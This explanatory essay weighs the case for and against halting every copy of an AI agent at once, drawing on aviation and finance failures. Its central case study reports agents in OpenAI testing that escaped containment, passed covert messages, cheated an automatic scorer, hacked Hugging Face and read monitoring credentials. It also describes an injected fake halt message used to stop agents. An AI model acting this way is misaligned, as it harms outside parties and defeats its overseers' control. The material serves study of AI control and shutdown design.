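# Should every copy of an AI agent stop at once? The case for and against fleet-wide halts

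## What a fleet-wide stop is and how it comes about

An AI agent is an AI system that can act through software tools or machinery as well as produce text. A customer service agent, for example, can answer a complaint, issue the refund, correct the record and book the courier. Companies run many copies of the same agent at once, and all the running copies that share a model or a control system make up a fleet. In a fleet-wide stop, all or nearly all of a fleet halts within a short time. Someone may order the stop, or the copies may stop individually, seconds apart, for the same reason.

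*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early plan for handling dangerous AI models already in use, noted that emergency shutdown is an old idea in nuclear power, finance and elevators. Shutting down AI agents became a political issue in 2026. That July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped the isolated computers meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents with separate tasks had found a way to leave each other messages and share their discoveries. In late July, two members of the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. By the end of September there were two more bills on controlling AI systems, according to McEachran's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026).

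### Many copies of one model

The core of an agent is a model, a very large file of numbers called weights, which training has fixed. To run a copy, a server applies those weights to a set of instructions and a task, and the surrounding software gives the copy access to tools. All copies have the same weights, but each has its own task and its own record of what it has done so far.

Definitions of "agent" vary. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a fairly demanding one: the system must work with little supervision, break a broad goal into steps, change things outside itself through tools, and cope with vague instructions. The Index documents 30 widely used products that met this definition at the end of 2025. Nearly all of them relied on three model families (GPT, Claude and Gemini), a reliance that the Index describes as a potential single point of failure.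 A fleet can therefore be much larger than any one product. If a developer withdraws a model, agents under many brand names may stop together, including some whose users never knew which model they were using. Nine of the 30 products let the customer choose between model providers, which offers a kind of fallback (another system, an earlier model or human staff to take over when an agent stops).

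A fleet-wide stop could affect a large number of copies. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitoring system reviewed tens of millions of runs by the company's internal coding agents in five months, or more than a hundred thousand a day. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million copies of a far more capable system on 6 percent of its computing power.

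The copies usually share more than their weights. They may also share standing instructions, a monitor, servers, a network connection and a login service, any of which can stop the whole fleet.

### Four routes to a simultaneous stop

The most familiar way to stop a whole fleet is a command that cuts access. The operator (the business that runs the agents, or the developer that supplies the model) revokes credentials, disconnects a network or turns off servers. In a hypothetical case, an engineer cancels one access key and 4,000 booking agents lose their model mid-task. This can be simple if a company controls the servers. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Michael Vermeer of the research institute RAND, who calls a local cutoff switch "probably technically trivial". But Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that larger systems run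 across many machines, so they can't be shut off at a single point. It also describes MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch, a commercial product that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's entire account.

Some operators don't have that choice. Of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined, 20 documented some way to pause or stop an agent, and four documented none although their agents run autonomously. On some business platforms, customers could only stop all agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment, so a customer with one misbehaving agent had to stop the whole fleet.

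A stop can also start from one monitor that watches all the copies. In this case the trigger (the rule, monitor or built-in safeguard that stops an agent when it fires) is outside the agents and applies the same standard to all of them. For example, a monitor might mistake a new log format for stolen passwords and suspend every agent that produces it. After the July incident, OpenAI connected monitors, which read its models' written reasoning, to alerts that page researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity in question unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says it aims to remove staff from this step and have "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

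A whole fleet can stop without an order or a central monitor if each copy has its own safeguard and all the copies meet the same input. For example, every copy in a purchasing fleet might open a supplier's price list on Monday morning that contains the words "emergency halt, all agents stop". In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) hid a message of this kind in data files, code and database results that agents read during their work. The message claimed that a human overseer had requested an emergency halt, and the agents could not check where it came from. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 runs, Grok 4.6 in 15, Fable 5 in one and Qwen 3.8 27B in none.

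Each of those runs was a separate test, so the figures give only a rough idea of how much of a real fleet would halt at once. They do show that a single sentence from an unknown source can be enough to halt an agent, and that the share that halts depends heavily on the model. Readiness to halt makes an agent easier to control but also easier to halt by mistake, so Qwen's result has a drawback. In similar runs, also without any check on the sender, Qwen failed to comply with 47.5 percent of genuine requests to stop.

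Finally, the copies can lose something they all need, such as power, a network connection or a login service. For instance, an expired security certificate could lock every copy out of the company's systems. OpenAI had a mild case in July 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face, when heavy traffic from its agents knocked out an internal service that supplied software packages. The company restarted its cybersecurity evaluations only after rebuilding the service.

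A loss of this kind can also be deliberate. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that every data-center chip could require a "keep-alive" message from the authorities each minute and stop operating without one. The advantage is that the authorities could stop an agent without sending an order it might ignore. But a broken transmitter would have the same effect as a decision to stop.

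### Refusing, pausing, ending and withdrawing

People use "shutdown" for several different events. An agent that refuses a task has not stopped, because it remains available for the next one, although customers may not notice the difference if every copy refuses everything. A pause halts a run but keeps its working state, so the agent can resume where it left off. Ending the process discards any unsaved working state but leaves the weights untouched, so the operator can start a fresh copy a moment later.

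Withdrawal goes further because it applies to the model itself. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish four forms of shutdown: removing the model from the market, powering off the part of the data center that hosts it, decommissioning it (which can include destroying its data and hardware), and halting new deployments until an independent review approves one. They place all four at the far end of a longer list, after limits on particular users, frequency of use, capabilities and applications. The AI Kill Switch Act covers a similar range. By Hall's account, it would require developers to maintain the ability to shut down their products, suspend them, or throttle them, which would leave them running.

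These distinctions matter most when the alarm turns out to be false. Staff can lift a mistaken pause in minutes. If they ended a process, they lose its unsaved work, and if they destroyed a model's weights, they may never recover the model.

### Why halting is not always safe

A stopped agent is in a safe state if it does no harm to whatever depends on it or surrounds it. An agent that has only been reading documents can stop safely at almost any moment, but a robotaxi can't stop safely in the middle of a junction. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the version on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system can, as appropriate, interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

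An agent paying a supplier's invoice might move $5,000 into a payment account, instruct the bank to send the money, and then mark the invoice as paid. If it is stopped before it instructs the bank, the money sits in the wrong account and the supplier waits. If it is stopped just afterwards, the money has gone but the company's books still show an unpaid invoice, and whoever picks up the work next may well pay it again. A bank's own database avoids this problem by ensuring that a transfer happens either completely or not at all. An agent that works across several companies' services generally has no such protection. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) observes that outside commitments such as payments often cannot literally be undone, and only 27 of the 435 works it covers provide any mechanism for rolling back an agent's changes.

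Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, measured this uncertainty by deliberately crashing agents' actions and comparing the agent software's records with what had happened in the target system. Simple set-ups carried out the action twice in 117 of the 200 cases where it was repeated after a crash. A fuller set-up, which logged each action in advance and checked with the target system afterwards, produced no duplicates. When Xu disabled the checking step, there were still no duplicates, but in all 100 cases where the crash came after the action had taken effect, the software could not determine whether it had. But the full set-up handled only about one-seventh as much work as the simplest one. Xu's actions were alerts, support tickets and case records in a test system on a single machine, so the rates will not apply to a bank.

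Failures that no experimenter caused support the same conclusion. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, examined recorded runs in which an agent's code failed after some of its changes had taken effect. They estimate that in about a quarter of confirmed cases, the agent did harm when it tried to recover. Two-thirds of these harmful recoveries repeated something the agent had already done, and the rest deleted user data or made a wrong change, such as ordering the wrong product. These failures came from faulty code, not a stop command, and most occurred in a single shopping application. But a replacement for a stopped agent also starts with half-finished work, and it probably knows less about that work than the original did.

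An operator can reduce the problem by letting each agent finish its current payment before it halts. But that takes time, and if the payments themselves are the danger, it lets those payments go through.

### False alarms, misses and correlation

Any trigger can be right or wrong in two ways, which gives four outcomes.

| | There is danger | There is no danger |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger fires | Justified stop | False alarm |
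| The trigger does not fire | Miss | Correct running |

(A power failure has no place in the table, because no trigger fires. To the people who depend on the fleet it looks much like a false alarm.)

With a fleet, it also matters whether the copies end up in the same cell of the table. Trigger correlation is how much more often triggers in different copies fire, or fail to fire, together than they would by chance. It is measured by a coefficient that is zero for independent triggers and one for triggers that always agree. It arises from common causes, which are single faults or inputs that make several supposedly separate safeguards err together. For example, ten thousand copies with the same weights and instructions that read the same misleading file will not judge it independently.

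Suppose each of these copies has a trigger that misfires on one day in a thousand. If the triggers misfire independently, about ten copies stop needlessly on a typical day. If they always misfire together, all 10,000 copies stop on one day in a thousand, and none stop needlessly on the other days. The average is ten needless stops per day in both cases, but a business can cover for ten missing agents, whereas losing all 10,000 at once may also overload the fallback systems.

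Suppose a real danger reaches every copy, and each trigger has a one-in-twenty chance of missing it. If the triggers are independent, around 500 agents keep running, and the chance of stopping the whole fleet is practically nil. If the triggers always agree, they stop every copy nineteen times out of twenty and none the other time. A complete stop that relies on safeguards inside the copies therefore requires correlated triggers. In principle, triggers could agree when there is danger and err separately when there is none. But the copies share weights, instructions and inputs in both situations, so a fleet that can stop all at once for a good reason can probably also do so for a bad one. The dispute is over when a complete stop is worth the risk of correlated false alarms.

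Supporters of fleet-wide halts argue that a fault in one copy is probably in all of them, and that a needless outage does less harm than a danger left running. Opponents of simultaneous stops argue that no single error should be able to remove a service everywhere, and that designers should keep triggers and shutdowns separate. A third group favors graduated restrictions, from blocking one user to shutting down a model, and would reserve the complete stop for the gravest dangers.

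## The case for stopping every copy at once

Supporters of fleet-wide stops treat a dangerous defect in one copy of an agent as a defect in the whole fleet until someone shows otherwise, because every copy runs on the same weights. A company with 10,000 employees learns very little about the rest when one clerk steals, but if one copy of an agent steals, the company has probably learned something about all of them. A copy that has behaved well so far may not have met the situation that brings out the fault.

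Supporters also argue that stopping only some copies is not enough while people investigate a problem. When agents pool their work, the copies still running inherit the notes of the stopped ones and carry on. Agents also act faster than investigators can work out which copies are at fault. And the people who would have to order a stop usually work for the company that would lose money from it, so supporters want to settle the conditions for a stop in advance, before anyone has a reason to argue against them.

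The main evidence is the incident that ended with OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had several chances to stop those agents earlier, so we can ask what a full stop would have achieved.

### From a note to a break-in

In the spring of 2026 OpenAI was training several research models it did not intend to release. Most of the agents in these runs were supposed to work alone. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the first message between them was sent on May 12, when an agent needed a file it could not reach. The agent left a note in an internal service that supplied software packages, asking any other agent to upload the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. By May 26 agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the service, partly by using information from the board. Around the same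 time an internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access. The agents kept using the message board and the internet through June.

The next warning came from ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test to measure the models' full ability. On June 26 agents in the test took administrator control of the package service, and a day later a security monitor raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. A week later the agents' traffic knocked out the service.

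On July 5, responders to that outage found that agents had taken over the service. The responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, fixed the weakness they knew about and built a fresh copy, which happened to erase the message board. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the response did not know about the board or understand the significance of the agents communicating with each other.

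By July 8 agents had internet access and a new message board. OpenAI later let three outside researchers, from the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research, examine the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board by July 13. Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer, and hoped that data stored at Hugging Face would show how it worked. On July 10 an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and posted them on the board. Agents broke into the company's servers the next day, and about 700 eventually took part. They went from one machine to administrator-level access across several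 groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13. Agents then turned to OpenAI's own network, where they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs only after an alert on July 19, and its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face on July 20. By July 23 they had reported that all runs of the research model's family were shut down, but on July 29 they found one more version and shut it down too.

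OpenAI also halted much more than the runs involved in the attack. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, then decided run by run what could resume. Customers noticed nothing, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack, remained on sale throughout.

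### What an earlier stop would have prevented

A full stop in late May would have halted the research model while it was still in training. The agents that rebuilt the board in July came from that model, which had trained while the first board and the internet route were open. When OpenAI reviewed one of the model's training runs, it found that serious forms of unauthorized communication, such as passing data to other agents, had become more common as training went on. Stopping in May might have kept the habit from growing stronger, but it would not have removed the likely source. OpenAI thinks the habit began with legitimate training in teamwork, which the agents then applied where nobody had allowed it.

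Stopping the evaluation on June 27 would have cut short the week that agents controlled the package service, and would probably have prevented the outage. The stop would have protected Hugging Face only if it had lasted, because the agents that attacked the company came from runs that started on or after July 7.

The case for a July stop is the clearest, but also the most awkward for supporters, because OpenAI did pause its cybersecurity evaluations for about two days early that month. Staff repaired the software but didn't change the model, and the agents were communicating again within about a day of the restart. If the evaluations had stayed off until someone understood the message board, this attack on Hugging Face could not have happened. That benefit would have come from the condition for restarting. Stopping every copy at once and restarting just as quickly would have failed in the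 same way. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers similarly doubt that better security controls alone will prevent further incidents as agents improve.

OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That would have given OpenAI another chance to stop every copy before the intrusion. But OpenAI expanded this monitoring with the incident in mind, so the result is weaker evidence of how early it would catch a different kind of misconduct.

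All these stops would have caused little disruption compared with halting a commercial fleet, because the agents were taking tests and no customers were waiting for the answers.

### Did the copies share the defect?

Data from Wijk and colleagues support the shared-defect argument. Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent joined it. Many recognized in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task but went ahead anyway.

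But those 533 were not a random sample. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and only about 1,200 used the main board. Those agents differed from the rest largely in their tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, and OpenAI found that 93 percent of the problems discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents seem to have been ready to cheat when they had a hopeless task, a great deal of time and contact with other agents. This gives some support to a full stop, because the agents that stayed off the board may have been no safer than the others and may just have been given easier problems.

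Opponents can point out that when OpenAI reran the test with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some conditions. This suggests that a developer can make the same weights much safer without switching them off, and it helps explain why OpenAI could keep selling GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether a hundredfold reduction is enough depends on the size of the fleet. If an agent misbehaves in one test run in 20, cutting that rate to one in 2,000 would still leave 500 misbehaving copies in a fleet of a million.

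Some agents refused to take part, although they ran on the same weights as the agents that misbehaved. OpenAI quotes one that saw the others breaking into Hugging Face, called it "clearly unethical" and stayed out. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset, and a few sabotaged the transfer of private data. A defect in the weights evidently makes misconduct more likely but not certain. Stopping every copy would have halted the agents that refused, too.

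Stopping every copy probably wouldn't have lost much. Refusals were rare, and some didn't last. One agent held back from running unauthorized code at Hugging Face, then carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The agents that refused didn't raise the alarm either. Wijk and colleagues searched the records for agents that considered telling a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

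A more serious problem is that the misconduct spread from one model to another. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI research model found material that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator control. Stopping every copy of one model would have missed the other. It would have made sense to stop everything that could reach the package service, whichever model it ran on. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during testing.

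### Why stopping some agents leaves the work going

If 1,000 agents work separately and someone stops 900 of them, about nine-tenths of the harm stops too. But if the agents pool their work, the remaining 100 have everything the 900 had learned, and the project can still succeed, though more slowly.

The agents on the message board deliberately pooled their work. The agent that founded the main board gave its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget, which then assigned work to many others. Agents near the end of their budgets volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the group. Some set up small programs to report to the board after their runs ended, so even a stopped agent could add to the shared knowledge.

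An accident then gave a rough test of a mass stop. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board ended at the same moment, including all 11 that Wijk and colleagues had identified as the attack's main coordinators. The three researchers don't know why, but they suspect an outside process killed the runs. Activity fell sharply but did not end. On July 13, the remaining agents got into Hugging Face's source code and again took administrator control of OpenAI's package service. Later, another group of agents found the board and adopted the first group's method for proving who had written a message.

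The drop in activity may have had other causes, since the agents had found little at Hugging Face that helped them with the scorer. Still, the sequence fits the pooled-work argument well. Losing many agents at once damaged the project far more than losing them one at a time would have. The survivors still had the notes they needed to continue, so a stop has to cover the shared notes as well as the agents, which supporters sometimes overlook. Otherwise, the next fleet can start where the last one finished. The reverse problem had occurred in early July, when OpenAI erased the notes but restarted the same model, which soon wrote new ones.

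### Sorting the guilty from the innocent

On the morning of July 11, roughly a fifth of the agents on the board were involved in the attack, and by that afternoon the great majority were. A responder who listed the guilty agents that morning would have had a badly outdated list by evening.

The later investigation shows how long it takes to compile a careful list. The three researchers worked at OpenAI for six days and used about $400,000 worth of computing to study some 1,300 records, most of them extremely long. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which made errors that took time to notice. The records were also not fully reliable, because about 7 percent contained entries that an agent had faked, though the fakes the researchers found were only small, obvious tests of the technique.

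This supports stopping every copy first and deciding afterwards which ones can restart, at least where agents can do serious damage within hours. After July, OpenAI restarted its research runs one at a time, as it became satisfied with each.

### What grounded aircraft can teach

Aviation regulators have long acted on the assumption that identical machines share faults, sometimes before they had proof. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 with 189 people on board, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019 with 157. Three days after the second crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded every 737 MAX in the country. Its order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), noted that the two versions were nearly identical in design and that similarities between the crashes raised "the possibility of a shared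 cause". Investigators later traced both crashes to the same flight-control software.

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX later than many other regulators did. *Boeing 737 Max 8s grounded in US, Canada after crashes* (Miller and Gillies, 2019) reported that some 40 countries had already acted while American regulators were still saying they had no data showing the jets were unsafe. The grounding lasted until November 2020. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* lists the requirements for carrying passengers again, including four design changes, a sensor test and a readiness flight for each airplane. By comparison, OpenAI's restart on July 7, two days after it discovered the takeover of its package service, looks hasty.

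In the second case, a fault affected the flight controls of an Airbus A320 on JetBlue flight 1230 on October 30, 2025. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an emergency directive on November 28 and attributed the weakness to a software update in an onboard computer. ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* explains that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls needed. Airlines had to ground any affected aircraft they had not fixed by November 30.

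Regulators acted against every aircraft that shared the defect, but they did not ground the A320 as a type. Aircraft without the faulty computer kept flying, and many of the others needed only to have the recent update reversed, which took a few hours at most, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue*. Regulators could limit their action to the affected aircraft because they knew which part was at fault. EASA's *AD 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency directive, identifies the affected computers by part number.

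A developer can sometimes do the same. If the trouble began with a new version of a model or a new tool, the developer can return to the old version or withdraw the tool. But a disposition to cheat can't be traced to a single part, because training spreads it through the weights. When nobody can tell which copies are free of it, the grounding of every 737 MAX is the closer precedent.

The comparison with aviation fails in other ways. The FAA's order let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing, and it allowed special flights without passengers to storage sites. An agent in the middle of a payment or a database repair may have no safe point at which to stop, and a command that stops every copy at once will interrupt many agents during such tasks. The timing also differs. Almost a month passed between the JetBlue flight and the emergency directive, whereas the agents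 at Hugging Face did most of their damage in two days. Aviation also offers no guidance on pooled work, because one 737 MAX does not continue the work of another.

### Deciding in advance

The late grounding in the United States shows what can happen when officials have to decide under pressure with incomplete evidence. An AI company faces the same problem with its own revenue at stake. OpenAI says that its tighter security brought "great cost and delays" to research. It held back reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on models it meant to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. The company accepted the expense and delays after a public break-in. It is much less clear that anyone would have accepted them in May because of some odd messages in a package service.

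Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, argued in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that a temporary pause by one company would not be enough. A company that stops alone may lose ground to rivals that carry on. This is one reason some supporters want the power to stop written into law, as in the AI Kill Switch Act.

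Money explains only part of what went wrong. OpenAI blames weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings, and has since set clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. A stop agreed in advance also helps with this problem, because it depends less on who is on call and what they know. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts is one such commitment.

Such a rule still has to list its triggers. In May, few people would have listed agents leaving each other notes as a reason to halt a training run. OpenAI acknowledges that agents can misbehave in new ways that fit neither its safety nor its security categories.

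Even a well-written rule leaves open whether a particular alarm is true. The arguments for a full stop assume that someone has found a real danger, and the incidents that support them are ones where the danger proved real. METR had documented 44 cases of agents from major developers misbehaving, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, but such a count leaves out false alarms. The alert of June 27 concerned suspicious network activity during a test that required agents to attack software. Suspicious activity is close to normal in such a test, so a rule strict enough to stop every copy that day might also have stopped them on many days when nothing was wrong.

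## The case against simultaneous stopping

Opponents of simultaneous stops accept that a copy of an agent can be dangerous and that someone should be able to stop it. They object to arrangements in which whatever stops one copy stops all of them, and they worry mainly about the effects when nothing is wrong. They make three main arguments.

One argument is that copies of an agent can't back one another up. Engineers usually protect a service by duplicating its parts. If two pumps each fail on one day in a hundred, for unrelated reasons, both will fail on the same day only about once in 10,000 days. But an input that stops one copy of an agent by mistake will probably stop the others too.

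Another argument is that a mass stop also halts the agents that could fill in for the ones that fail. Suppose 20 companies use agents to process pharmacy orders, each handling 5 percent of a country's orders. If one company's agents stop, the other 19 companies can cover for it by handling about 5 percent more orders each. If ten companies' agents stop, the other ten have to double their output. If all 20 companies depend on one model and someone halts it, no agents are left to process the orders. The harm therefore grows faster than the number of stopped agents.

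Opponents also argue that stopping can itself be dangerous when agents run something continuous, such as a power grid or a robotaxi in traffic, because these systems can still cause harm when nothing is controlling them.

The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece against the AI Kill Switch Act, makes a much more sweeping claim in its title. Two official inquiries into failures of far simpler software provide better evidence. In each failure, a main system and its backup shut down together.

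### Ariane 5 flight 501

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the launch sequence began. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to two units, identical in hardware and software, that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. One supplied the data for steering while the other ran alongside it, ready to take over if the main computer detected a failure.

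Both units also ran a routine that aligned their sensors before launch. It had no use after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. Engineers had designed it that way for an earlier rocket, Ariane 4, so that they could quickly restart a countdown interrupted late, and they kept the feature for Ariane 5, which didn't need it.

Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 37 seconds into the sequence, a number related to that speed became too large for the 16-bit format the routine tried to store it in. The backup unit registered an error and shut down. The active unit did the same about a twentieth of a second later. It then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, the rocket veered sharply, and the force of the air broke it apart.

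The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after an error of any kind. This rule made sense for random hardware faults, which the designers had assumed would cause the errors. If a chip fails in one unit, that unit should stop before it sends bad data, and the other unit, whose chips are probably fine, should take over. But a software mistake is present in both units from the start. Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this type of error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected because they thought the values could not grow large enough to matter. The inquiry found no evidence that anyone had checked this against the rocket's planned trajectory.

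Shutting down both of Ariane 5's inertial reference units led to the loss of the rocket. It protected nothing, because the units were healthy and the flight no longer needed the routine that had failed. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, the decision to stop the processor "finally proved fatal", since a unit that restarts in flight cannot easily work out its orientation again. The board recommended that no sensor be allowed to stop sending its best estimate. It also wanted engineers to treat software as faulty until they had shown it was correct, the opposite of what the designers had assumed.

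### The UK air traffic failure of 2023

August 28, 2023, was a public holiday and one of the busiest days of the year for UK aviation. At 08:32, a flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris reached NATS, the company that runs air traffic control over the UK. The plan was valid, but within about 20 seconds it had stopped both the system that processed flight plans and its backup. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the UK's aviation regulator, appointed an independent panel to find out why, and the panel's final report is the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

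The software had to work out where the flight would enter and leave UK airspace. It found the entry point, but the real exit point was missing from the airline's original plan, so it searched for a nearby point that the plan did include. It chose DVL, the code for Deauville in France, but the DVL in the plan stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which the aircraft would pass long before it reached the UK. The software therefore calculated that the flight would leave UK airspace before entering it. Because this was impossible, the main system disconnected itself. The backup took over, received the same plan, made the same mistake and disconnected itself too.

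NATS had foreseen that two places might share a code and had described how the software should handle it. The manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, missed this requirement when it wrote the program, and the software processed more than 15 million flight plans before one exposed the omission.

Much as with Ariane, the designers meant the backup mainly for hardware failures, so they gave the two systems separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds but the same software. NATS told the panel that the main obstacle to using different software was the cost of developing and checking it, though it does so in its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio. Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the backup should never have received data that had just stopped the main system.

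This stop was better justified than Ariane's, because controllers use the processed plans to direct aircraft and a false route could mislead them. NATS argued that the software could not determine whether one plan or many were affected, so shutting down and calling an engineer was safest. The failure caused no safety incidents. The panel still thought the system should have been able to set the troublesome plan aside.

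However, the panel put the total cost of the stop at roughly £75 million to £100 million. Staff could enter about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, whereas the system typically processed 800 in a busy hour. Limits on departures began at 11:00 and tightened until 13:00, and NATS did not lift the last of them until 18:03. NATS says in its own report that about three-quarters of the planned flights operated, but some 300,000 people had their flights canceled and another 95,000 had delays of more than three hours, according to Aviation News.

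Part of the trouble was that the CAA took too narrow a view of what makes a stop safe. It had not audited the upgrades to the system, partly because it judged that a failure would have little effect on safety. That judgment was correct, but it did not consider stranded passengers. The panel recommended that the CAA also consider how much traffic could still fly after a system stopped.

Restarting was difficult too. The software removed a plan from the queue only after processing it, so the Los Angeles plan stayed at the front and stopped the system again whenever engineers reconnected it. An agent fleet could fail in a similar way if its operator's software passes every unfinished job to the next free copy. A document that triggers the safeguard in one copy would go to a second copy, then a third, and could halt much of the fleet without anyone ordering a stop.

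### Switching off an AI engine in a financial market

Most faults at NATS cause passengers no delays, because something else can usually do the failed system's work. The company has about 270 systems, and its report lists only two faults in 2023 that caused delays. On August 28, however, the main system and its backup stopped together, leaving the work to staff, who could do less than a tenth of it.

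Some economists have a similar worry about financial markets, where the substitutes are other buyers and sellers. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, explain that a market can absorb a shock when its participants see the world differently, because some sell while others buy. They expect AI to reduce these differences, because only the largest institutions can afford to build the most advanced systems and most others will have to buy from a handful of vendors. These systems may calm small shocks but amplify large ones. If they all sell at once, a crisis that once took days or weeks could unfold in minutes or hours.

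Exchanges already suspend trading when prices fall too fast, but Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *How the Financial Authorities Can Respond to AI Threats to Financial Stability*, suspect that a kill switch for AI would be less workable than regulators think. They say nobody may know "how the system will function if a key engine is turned off". They use "engine" to mean an AI system that advises on financial decisions or makes them.

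Suppose several banks use the same AI agent to manage their cash. A trading halt would stop them from selling shares for a while, but they could still make payments and work out what they owed. If a regulator turned off every copy of the agent, they might be unable to make payments or work out what they owed, just when other banks wanted to know whether they were sound.

Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, repeats the warning that a shutdown might cause more disruption than it prevents. He adds that AI systems in different institutions interact and may anticipate attempts to shut them down and adapt. For example, a system that expects a halt once prices fall 10 percent has a reason to sell when they have fallen 9 percent.

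Instead of a kill switch, the two economists favor emergency lending that starts automatically when market indicators cross a set threshold. If the central bank has committed to step in after a certain fall in prices, trading engines have no incentive to coordinate on strategies that pay only if prices fall further. The trigger would also affect many firms at once, with no human decision in between. But if it went off by mistake, unneeded loans made against collateral would usually be much easier to reverse than the sudden loss of a system that banks depended on.

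Danielsson and Uthemann's argument against switching off an AI engine remains a conjecture, because they offer no case in which someone tried it. Their account of a crisis could even support a halt. If every engine is selling within the same few minutes, leaving them all running may be worse than stopping them. Regulators should find out how a market works without an engine before they rely on the power to turn it off. A test on a quiet day would help only partly because, as Danielsson and Uthemann point out, nobody can predict how banks and governments will react to serious stress.

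### Does the argument survive a true alarm?

Supporters of fleet-wide stops can accept most of this and still disagree with the conclusion. Both shutdowns were mistakes, because Ariane's units were healthy and the Los Angeles flight plan was valid. In the supporters' view, the inquiries found fault with shared errors and missing fallbacks, but didn't show that stopping every copy after a true alarm is wrong. If both flight-plan systems really had been about to send false routes to controllers, stopping only one would have made no sense.

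The timing of the air traffic failure helps their case. NATS keeps a four-hour store of processed plans, so controllers still had data after both systems stopped, and flight restrictions began almost two and a half hours later. During that time, the engineer with the right expertise was on call at home and needed an hour and a half to reach the site. Nobody contacted the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, until more than four hours after the failure. It then found the solution in about 30 minutes, with help from NATS engineers who had already ruled out several causes. Still, an earlier call might have prevented much of the disruption, even though both systems had stopped within seconds of each other.

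A good fallback would also have helped, but keeping one ready is expensive. NATS estimated that doing 80 percent of the system's work by hand would require about 200 extra staff during the busiest seven months of the year, at an annual cost of £10.75 million. The failure in August 2023 cost as much as seven to nine years of that extra staffing. The panel agreed that a fallback on this scale was not justified, partly because NATS expected more manual entry to produce more errors. A company that replaces most of its staff with agents will face a similar choice, and it may no longer have enough people who know how to do the work.

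The supporters' reply also assumes that an alarm is either true or false. In the air traffic case, the software had correctly detected an impossible route, but the problem affected only one flight plan. Ariane's error was also real, though it did not matter to the flight. Alarms in an agent fleet will often be equally ambiguous. One copy might really have sent a customer's data to the wrong address, but at first nobody would know whether the fault lay in the model, a tool or that customer's file. Supporters would stop every copy until someone found out. NATS gave much the same reason for shutting down its whole system, and the panel was not persuaded.

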